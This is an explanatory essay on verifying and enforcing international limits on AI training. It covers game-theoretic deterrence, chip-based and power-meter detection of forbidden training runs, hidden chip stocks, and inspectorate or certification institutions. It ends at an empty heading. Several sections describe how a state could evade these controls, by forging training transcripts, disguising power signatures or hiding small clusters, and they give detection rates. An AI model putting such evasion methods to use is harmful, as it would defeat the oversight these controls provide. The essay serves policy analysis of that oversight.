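# Verification and enforcement against free-riding in international AI agreements

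## Why states free-ride on AI agreements and what would deter them

In an international AI agreement, states commit to hold back some part of AI development, for example by training no model above a certain size or by pausing work on the most capable systems for a few years. Supporters of such agreements worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders, through an accident or a loss of control, and that governments racing each other will accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Like climate and fisheries treaties, these agreements are vulnerable to free-riding, in which a state gains by letting others hold back while it carries on. The two broad remedies are verification, the procedures by which one party checks whether another keeps its commitments, and enforcement, the penalties for a state that breaks an agreement or refuses to join it.

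### Restraint as a public good

A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good because no one can be excluded from it and one person can benefit without leaving less for others. If the United States stopped training its largest AI models and the risk fell, people in Brazil and China would be safer too, whether or not their governments had given anything up. But the losses from holding back fall on the countries that do so.

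If anything, the comparison with pollution understates the problem. A country that refuses to cut its emissions saves the cost of cutting them, but one that keeps training models while its rivals pause avoids the cost of pausing and also gains an advantage over them, possibly one that matters militarily.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett treated problems like ozone depletion and overfishing as versions of the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A third party that could enforce the bargain would solve the problem, but countries have no such party above them. A treaty therefore has to enforce itself, which means each member must find it worthwhile to stay in and comply. Barrett points out that a state need not join a treaty, and if it does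 join, nobody can reliably force it to keep its word.

A state can free-ride by staying outside the agreement and benefiting from other states' restraint, or by signing and then secretly breaking the rules. Verification helps against secret cheating because it raises the chance that a hidden training run is discovered. It doesn't help against a state that openly stays out, because inspectors have nothing hidden to find. Such a state will join only if it is rewarded for joining or penalised for staying out, for example by losing trade. Barrett criticised the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for working hard on targets and timetables while neglecting participation and enforcement. An AI treaty with excellent inspections would still neglect participation if it gave outsiders no incentive to join.

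### The payoff game

Take two states, each of which can either pause its most advanced AI work or advance. Four payoffs matter to each of them:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | C (mutual restraint) | S (waiting while the rival advances) |
| **State advances** | T (undetected breakout) | R (race) |

The standard assumption is that each state most prefers to advance while its rival holds back (T), then for both to hold back (C), then for both to advance (R), and least prefers to hold back while its rival advances (S). Each state then does better by advancing whatever its rival does, since it prefers T to C and R to S. Both therefore advance, although both would have preferred C.

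Now suppose they sign an agreement to pause, with inspections, and one of them considers cheating while the other complies. With probability p the inspectors catch it. The rival then restarts its own programme, so the cheat falls back to R, and it also pays some penalty F. With probability 1 − p it gets away with the breakout and collects T. Cheating is therefore worth p(R − F) + (1 − p)T on average, against C for complying, and a little rearranging shows that it fails to pay when

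p > (T − C) / (T − R + F)

The numerator is what a successful cheat gains over an honest member, and the denominator is the difference between getting away with cheating and getting caught. Suppose, for illustration, that T = 10, C = 6 and R = 2. With no penalty, the chance of detection, p, must exceed 4/8, or 0.5, to deter cheating. With a penalty of 8, it need only exceed 4/16, or 0.25. Penalties and inspections can therefore partly substitute for each other, and states that will not tolerate intrusive inspectors might get the same deterrence from a harsher penalty. But some state has to impose the penalty, usually at some harm to itself, and every member would rather leave that to another.

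The same payoffs illustrate why the open outsider is a separate problem. In a two-state game, refusing to sign brings on the race, and the refuser gets 2 instead of 6. With many states, this threat weakens. The members may go on pausing because they care more about restraining each other than about one absentee, and the absentee then gets close to 10. It will join only if the penalty for staying out, or the reward for joining, is worth more than T − C, which is 4 here under any inspection regime. Barrett similarly criticizes theorists who model every such problem with two players, because adding a third already changes the game a great deal.

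The formula also assumes that detection comes in time. A detected cheat returns to R only if the rival can still respond. If the secret programme has already produced a decisive lead, the cheat keeps T even if detected. So p must be the probability of detection within the response window, the time a state has to act on a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive.

### Could danger alone be enough?

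Some would dispute that T is larger than C. If a breakout carries a serious chance of destroying the country that attempts it, along with everyone else, then even an undetected breakout is worth less. Suppose both governments value it at 5 instead of 10. Neither now wants to cheat on a partner that complies, so the agreement needs no penalties. But the governments still face an assurance problem. R is still better than S, so a government that expects its rival to race will race too. If S = 0, a government that thinks its rival will pause with probability q gets 6q from pausing and 5q + 2(1 − q) from advancing, so it will pause only if q is above two-thirds. Verification is still useful here, but its purpose is to reassure each government that the other is pausing.

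*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a formula for estimating how dangerous AI would have to be for this to hold. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates T by adding the value a country places on survival to the value it places on strategic control, multiplying the sum by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and subtracting the cost of development. In his illustrative example, survival is worth 1, control is worth 4, and a breakout by one country carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. T is then 3.2 and C is 2.5. Gan does not pursue the hopeful case in which T is below C, but his formula produces it once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 34 percent. Many people who work on AI risk would not consider that figure extreme. The scenario on which Gan bases his model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance that full-speed development ends in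 catastrophe at 75 percent.

Still, it would be unwise to rely on this, because governments respond to the danger they perceive, and the government most likely to break out is the one that thinks the danger is exaggerated or that its own engineers can handle it. Great danger can also weaken deterrence. If a race is bad enough, a state that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting rather than restart and make things worse. S is then above R, so the threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters anyone. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into his game, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leading country is in this position for the first 6.1 months of a pause. The threat becomes credible only after that, when safety research has made a race survivable enough.

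Barrett encountered the assurance argument in environmental policy, where some scholars held that many international problems are coordination games, in which everyone wants to do what the others do. He agreed that many are, but argued that the hard ones are not and that these need treaties with enforcement. He also noted that sanctions on non-members can make joining a coordination game, in which each state prefers to join as long as enough others do, even though supplying the good itself remains a prisoners' dilemma.

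### How long the response window stays open

Most of Gan's paper is about the timing assumption. He imagines a leader and a follower six months behind, both of which stop improving their models but continue safety research. The follower then secretly starts improving its models again, and Gan asks how long it would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

The follower advances by doing its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap narrows, leaving only the slower research. Closing a six-month gap therefore takes 12 months.

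But the pause halts model development without limiting compute, the processing power available for AI work. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months and that research capacity doubles every year as a result. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, and it catches up in 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. A rule that cheating must be detected within a year would seem adequate at signing, but by month 12 the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up. Detection ten months into a secret programme would then satisfy the rule but come too late.

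Deterrence requires more monitoring when the window is shorter. In Gan's game, inspectors uncover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings per month, so the chance of catching it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). His payoffs (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, no extra penalty) require a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, so m has to rise as w shrinks. However, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating (C − R). That caps m at about 0.056, or one finding every 18 months. At that rate the window must be at least 6.89 months long, and the follower's catch-up time drops below this in month 18.9.

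| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

In the "yes" rows, cooperation can hold if both sides expect it to, but mutual racing remains a possible outcome.

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window can shrink to 3.45 months and cooperation holds through month 31.8. Cooperation doesn't break down at that date. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and from month 31.8 on, the scheduled restart comes before a cheat could catch up, so his game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Gan includes no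 penalty beyond the return to the race, but one is easy to add to his formulas. If a caught cheat also lost 1.0, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months, which his catch-up path reaches around month 30. The penalty would therefore extend cooperation nearly as much as halving the cost of monitoring, assuming someone imposes it.

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time, and a defence ministry would probably want better odds. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings per month even at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for. Rivals can also be too closely matched for an agreement to begin. At the baseline monitoring cost, this happens when the follower has as much compute as the leader but is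 still six months behind, because it catches up in 4.4 months.

These dates deserve very little weight, as Gan openly acknowledges. He assumes the payoffs, the risks behind them, the monitoring cost of 27 and the 12-month window he gives the leader (the time in which the follower must catch a secret advance by the leader). The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario and are judgments, not measurements. Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. Gan also counts the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen level, although in his own simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The direction of the result is more reliable. In every variation he tries where there is a window to begin with, the window is shorter after two years than at the start, because chips keep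 accumulating. An agreement that capped chips as well as models would therefore prevent this shortening, if inspectors could count the chips.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any such agreement, have started talking about AI. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that they had held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Xinhua reported that the next round would be in November, and the White House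 said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

It is unconfirmed whether that exchange took place. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a dialogue in Shenzhen that would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but the Reuters account of the results, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Its main AI news is that, according to Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He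 described no way to verify this, and doing so would be hard because the same weapon can often run with or without a person approving its actions.

None of this is a verified limit on AI development. The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. With no limit to break, p and F do not yet apply to anything. The incident channel could still provide some assurance, since a government that can explain an accident quickly is less likely to be mistaken for one that is breaking out. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

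## Detecting a forbidden training run

The payoff game assumed a value for p. In practice, p depends on how well inspectors can find a training run that a government wants to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips running for weeks or months. Those chips come from very few factories and use a great deal of electricity, so large numbers of them are hard to hide. Their use is much easier to hide, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one training a permitted model. Most proposals therefore start from the chips and try to establish what each one has been used for.

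### Shavit's design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design that much of the later work builds on. A Prover, the company or government that owns the chips, must show that it is complying, and a Verifier checks the chips. Shavit assumes that the Prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, and treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

The first component is firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. At random moments, it briefly freezes the chip and copies whatever part of a model's weights is in memory to the Prover's own storage. The chip records only a hash, a short string computed from the copy. The hash identifies the copy because nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash. The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could load weights from a permitted training run just before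 each snapshot.

The Verifier can't tell from a fingerprint alone how the weights were produced. The Prover must therefore keep a transcript of each training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. It gives the Verifier hashes of all this and must match every snapshot to a transcript that would have produced it. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the Verifier reruns only a few stretches between neighbouring checkpoints. If the transcript is accurate, training from one checkpoint on the recorded data should end very close to the next. Small hardware-level differences add up and prevent an exact match, so the test has to allow some tolerance.

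Because neither side would trust the other's computers with this, Shavit proposes a small cluster that both have vetted, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The Prover loads the real files, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the chosen stretches. It outputs only a pass or a fail, so the Verifier never sees the model or the data. The same cluster can test whether the run obeyed the agreement, for example by adding up its compute or measuring the finished model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

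None of this works if the Prover has chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features small enough for efficient training. Monitors would count the chips made at these plants and track them through packaging to the final owner. If any went missing, their last holder would be held responsible.

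Finally, inspectors examine a random sample of the chips in the directory. They check each chip's serial number against its entry, read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering. The tampering check matters because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its security features, but rarely without leaving damage. Inspectors can visit the data centre, or the owner can send the chips to a neutral site.

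### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the agreement forbids runs above H FLOP. The Prover owns C chips, each capable of a FLOP per day, and spreads a forbidden run over T days. It needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). Inspectors sample chips every M days. If a chip takes f snapshots per day on average, it has taken at least one during that period with probability 1 − e^(−fM). To catch the run with probability p, the number of chips s that inspectors must examine in each period is

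s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × M/T

The second logarithm contains the chance that one inspection finds nothing. The formula gives the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that all of them find nothing to 1 − p.

One of Shavit's cases is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 30 days on 3,820 chips, which is 3.8 percent of the owner's total. With one snapshot every ten days, 95 percent of the chips involved will hold evidence after a month, so each chip inspected has a 3.6 percent chance of being one of them. Inspectors need to examine 63 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of detecting the run. A 32 percent chance, which was enough to make cheating unprofitable in Gan's example, would require examining 11.

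Slowing the training run down barely helps a violator. A run spread over a full year needs only 314 chips, but inspectors get about twelve chances to find one of them, and the total comes to 771 inspections a year, as in Shavit's table.

Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. A snapshot is incriminating only if the model had already passed H when the chip took it, and a run that stops just above H leaves almost no such snapshots. To catch runs at the legal limit, inspectors can set H to half that limit, which roughly doubles their work. They can also use a lower H to catch a run before it finishes. This may be necessary because the basic scheme guarantees detection within a month after the run ends, and by then it may be too late to respond.

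A government could also split a run among several companies so that each contributes only a small share of its chips. To address this, Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as one pool. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use data from the research group Epoch AI to put that pool at 20.2 million chips. The figure actually counts H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power in which a faster chip counts as several H100s. It is for the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The unit makes little difference because the formula depends on total computing power, a × C. But a cheat would prefer the fastest chips, so inspectors would have to sample those more often, in proportion to their speed.

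With that pool, a 90 percent chance of catching a 10^26 FLOP run requires about 15,400 chip inspections a year. Shavit assumes one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would require about 15 inspectors. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would require ten times as many inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

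However, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (updated November 2026). If it kept that pace through 2026, the stock is now close to 50 million H100-equivalents, and the two limits would require about 37 and 370 inspectors, respectively. Even 370 inspectors would cost little compared with what governments spend on AI, so the number of inspectors is probably the design's smallest problem.

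### What the design left open

The biggest gap in 2023 was the lack of a proven way to check that a training transcript was genuine. Shavit adapted the idea of rerunning short stretches of training from proof-of-learning, a method for showing who trained a model. The forger in proof-of-learning is an outsider who has only the finished model, whereas the forger in Shavit's setting is the Prover, who has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training itself. Shavit's definition requires a good protocol to accept honest transcripts with high probability, take at most J time to run, and ensure that a convincing fake takes at least F time to produce. Nobody had a protocol that provably did this with a small J and a large F, and researchers had already fooled the original proof-of-learning checks.

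Some forgeries are easy to block. A Prover might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Requiring every run to begin from random weights generated by a known procedure would prevent this. Verifiers can also make the Prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record, and they can keep some of their tests secret.

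Shavit acknowledged other gaps too. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them, let alone upgrade them. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until it can, some chips need an exemption, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor, which makes it almost worthless to a state deciding whether to trust a rival. The scheme also doesn't cover small training runs or the copying of a forbidden model once it exists.

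### Evidence from outside the chip

Researchers have since mostly tried to avoid relying on any single method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own.

| Layer | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips record their own activity | Unsolved technical and security problems; may require replacing old chips |
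| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total use, which must match declared use | Can be added to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to implement |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare answers | Simple, with precedents |
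| Intelligence | States collect their own information | Already in use, and needs no cooperation |

The taps and sensors address two of Shavit's gaps. They work on older chips, and a meter measures all the power a facility uses, so unexplained consumption would show up even if the owner called it climate modelling. The transcript problem remains, and Baker and colleagues list tests for forged data and code among the open research problems. They expect that states could get around both the chip-based and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. They also consider only runs that use thousands of chips for months, so their proposals do not cover small runs.

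Layering detection methods is useful because weak evidence adds up. Three independent methods that each had a one in three chance of catching a cheat would together catch it about 70 percent of the time. But the layers that are ready now are the least likely to fail independently. A government that staffs a secret project with a small, loyal team weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and probably hinders foreign intelligence services as well. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, the 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, relies on a similar mixture of inspectors, devices and human sources. If so, it would have the same weakness.

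In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could reveal training in a facility that claims only to run finished models for users. When many chips train a model together, they all calculate and then all exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use rises and falls with the cycle, whereas serving users produces irregular fluctuations. The cycle's frequency drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

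The test of the detection method used simulated five-minute power recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 without for each setting, and the alarm was set to go off falsely in 1 percent of recordings. When the operator didn't try to hide the run, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, however much the rhythm of the power draw drifted. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected only 23 percent when the drift was moderate. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second.

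Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Most failed or greatly slowed the training. The best one hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but a training run lasts much longer than five minutes. When the researchers combined the evidence over time, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run, they caught 44 percent of these disguised runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all of the rest would have escaped this test however long it continued. In a small experiment with a real language model, the disguise also made training take 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

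These are good numbers, but they come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. The researchers simulated ordinary use themselves and had no measurements to check the simulation against. The method detects a regular rhythm in power use, which some innocent workloads also have. Equipment that smooths a building's power use could remove the signal unless the meter is closer to the chips. The meter also can't show whether a run exceeds the legal limit, so it would be most useful at a site whose operator has promised to do no training at all.

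### Undeclared chips

Metering can't detect a training run in a building that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the task into three parts: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping newly made chips from being diverted, and finding existing undeclared chips. They think the search for undeclared chips will fail first.

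They reason that monitoring declared facilities and controlling new chips both involve chips already known to exist. If a declared facility proves too difficult to monitor, its power can be cut as a last resort. New chips depend on a handful of companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Undeclared chips can't be found by monitoring a few companies in this way. But if new chips are under control, the hidden stock can't grow, so finding it is mainly a problem at the start of an agreement.

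Satellites can find large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that would look odd on a building of its size. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The claim that detection is reliable above 10 megawatts rests on one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably detect more than this classifier, but a facility that a state actively hides is probably harder to find than those in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

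Paper records reveal more. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a named company. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million have other owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories among these, and most are not deliberately concealing their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a serious effort. Knowing the owner also doesn't tell an inspector where the chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres as covering 15 percent of the world's chips, but by September 2026 it had reached an estimated 44 percent of computing power across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is impressive for outsiders working from public sources, and inspectors under a treaty that required declarations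 would start with much more information.

Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how many chips a violation takes. Shavit's figure for the speed of an H100 gives a rough answer:

| Limit on training (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power use (MW) | Inspections a year for 20.2 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 31,700 | 32 | 1,500 |
| 10^26 | 3,170 | 3 | 15,400 |
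| 10^25 | 317 | 0.3 | 154,000 |
| 10^24 | 32 | 0.03 | 1.5 million |

Real training uses chips less efficiently than this, so the actual clusters would be a few times larger, but a secret run of 10^26 FLOP could still fit in a building that satellites might miss. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be visible at a single site, but it would use only about 3 percent of the million unaccounted-for chips. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict limit. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. Under the two lower limits, inspectors would have to find clusters the size of a server room.

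### A falling threshold

Any fixed limit also becomes less useful over time, because better algorithms allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute. An agreement meant to prevent a particular capability would have to keep lowering its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how fast the limit would have to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This is a poor guide to how fast training compute requirements fall, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer, which may take more training compute.

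Suppose the training compute needed for some dangerous capability falls threefold each year. Within two years, a limit of 10^26 would have to drop to about 10^25, and the hidden cluster needed to break it would shrink from about 3,200 H100s to 350. Inspections of declared chips would have to increase threefold a year, or nearly eightfold if the world's chip stock also kept growing 2.6-fold a year. At the faster rate, the 15 inspectors would become more than 900 after two years. A cap on chip production would remove the growth due to new chips, but it wouldn't affect the chips already hidden, which would become more dangerous every year until they wore out.

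Changes in how developers use compute also make detection harder. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the results, so much of the work is running the model. Shavit notes that a Prover can't commit in advance to data the model has yet to produce, which removes one of his better defences against forgery. Kimpson and colleagues limit their results to training with a regular rhythm, and it is unclear how well those results would apply to reinforcement learning. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training that builds on an existing model, which about 40 H100s could reach in a month.

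Running finished models also takes up a larger share of compute than it used to. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This makes it easier to hide a forbidden training run among legitimate activity. A state could also obey a training limit and use its chips to run many more copies of the models it already has, which would not be a violation.

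## Choosing who inspects and who certifies

Sampling chips and metering power supplies produces evidence, but somebody still has to collect it, decide whether it shows a violation and respond. Most proposals borrow from one of two kinds of existing institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors into nuclear sites. The bodies that oversee aviation and shipping audit governments, and leave each government to supervise its own companies. Applied to AI, the two designs would work like this:

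| | Inspectorate on the IAEA model | Certification of states |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | Data centres and training runs | A government's AI laws and how well it enforces them |
| Who acts on a violation | The UN Security Council | Every certified state, through its trade laws |
| Secrets at risk | Model weights, training methods, the location of chips | Mainly the technical knowledge needed to write good standards |
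| Penalty for staying out | None built in | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |

### The nuclear inspectorate and its record

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors who find a problem report it to a board of 35 states, 13 of which hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The agency can't punish a state itself, but the board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or take military action. Each UN member has to carry out the sanctions itself.

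In Iran, this process was slow. An exiled opposition group exposed the country's secret programme in 2002, and IAEA inspections confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In 2015, Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. A penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if the state expects to avoid it by complying. But the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran then began to comply less.

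North Korea is a clearer case of detection without enforcement. In 1992, inspectors found that its declaration of plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea refused them access to two suspect sites, and the board referred it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea froze its reactors under a 1994 deal with the United States, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test, 13 years after the referral. By comparison, the response window in Gan's example is never longer than a year.

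An AI inspectorate's referrals to the Security Council could lead to penalties against a smaller state, but not against the United States or China, the two countries whose restraint matters most, because both can veto the Council's resolutions. The IAEA has not shown that it can police great powers either. Its treaty inspections verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI*.

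The START treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for inspections between rivals, and they worked without an intermediary agency. Under START I, each side could inspect the other at short notice and keep staff at certain facilities around the clock, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. This arrangement depended on relations between the two governments. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but it became harder to confirm that they did.

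### How intrusive an AI agency could be

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization that could start by setting safety standards and helping governments adopt them, and might later monitor compliance. The lightest monitoring would be self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive organisation would audit each country's regulations and sometimes check that the country enforces them. The most intrusive would find and inspect large data centres, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

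Self-reporting does almost nothing to deter deliberate cheats, who will report that they are complying. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes self-reporting requirements for AI developers in the EU, the United States and China, and says that outside verification is still necessary.

Ho and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join by offering technical and financial help, giving members access to advanced AI or compute, and restricting imports of AI from countries that the organisation hasn't certified. They also note that many states that aren't full members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, still follow its rules because they see them as in their own interest.

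Ho and colleagues are much less confident about monitoring between rivals. They think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult" because each state would fear that the other was cheating secretly and that inspections would expose its own secrets. Negotiations over biological weapons failed partly for this reason. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information, and defectors eventually revealed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. Ho and colleagues see two grounds for hope: great powers may share an interest in safety, and automated monitoring might one day allow closer inspection of training runs without revealing their contents.

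### Certifying governments

The certification proposal, which Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie also worked on, takes the middle option, auditing governments, and adds a penalty. A group of states would found an International AI Organization (IAIO) and agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI. Each state would put the standards into its own law and have a domestic regulator enforce them.

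In an example from Trager and colleagues, the law would require three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train or release a model that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, and would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware before starting. The second would be for companies that train models above some amount of compute, and would depend on their security and past compliance. The third would be for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. Their operators would have to account for every chip they buy, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

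The IAIO would then audit the state, checking whether its laws meet the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. FATF already audits countries in a similar way, rating them on 11 outcomes. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, but its government would still impose any penalties.

The penalty for failing the audit, or for never applying, is the loss of trade. Certified states would ban imports of AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues call this conditional market access and think the safety and security exceptions in world trade law would permit it. These restrictions address states that openly stay outside the agreement, which inspections can't deter.

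### Who pays for the punishment

As with other penalties, each member would rather leave the trade bans to others, because its chip makers would lose customers and its businesses would lose access to some AI products. This is called second-order free-riding.

To solve this, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with uncertified states would lose its own certificate and therefore its access to the certified market. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to get the international rules changed.

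Limiting certified states to trading AI with each other could keep them certified, but only if they make up enough of the market. Suppose the AI trade open to a typical state is worth 100, certified states account for a share s of it, and meeting the standards costs 10. A certified state gets 100s − 10. A state that gives up its certificate can trade only with other outsiders and gets 100(1 − s). Staying certified is worthwhile if s is above 0.55. When certified states make up 70 percent of the market, staying is worth 60 and leaving is worth 30. But if a member with 20 percent of the market leaves, the certified share falls to 50 percent. Staying is then worth 40 and leaving is worth 50, so the others have reason to leave too.

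Trager and colleagues think a few key markets could trigger this cascade by leaving, and that the agreement would then fall back to voluntary trade bans, if it survived at all. The strict version would also take more political will to launch.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the IAIO could begin with a few major players. In their example, those players would need to control more than half the market or something outsiders can't replace. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for the second option, because so few companies can make them.

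The condition also doesn't completely remove second-order free-riding. If a large member stops enforcing the bans, the IAIO has to withdraw that member's certificate, and the remaining members lose their trade with it. They would therefore have a strong reason to hope for a lenient audit.

### What aviation shows

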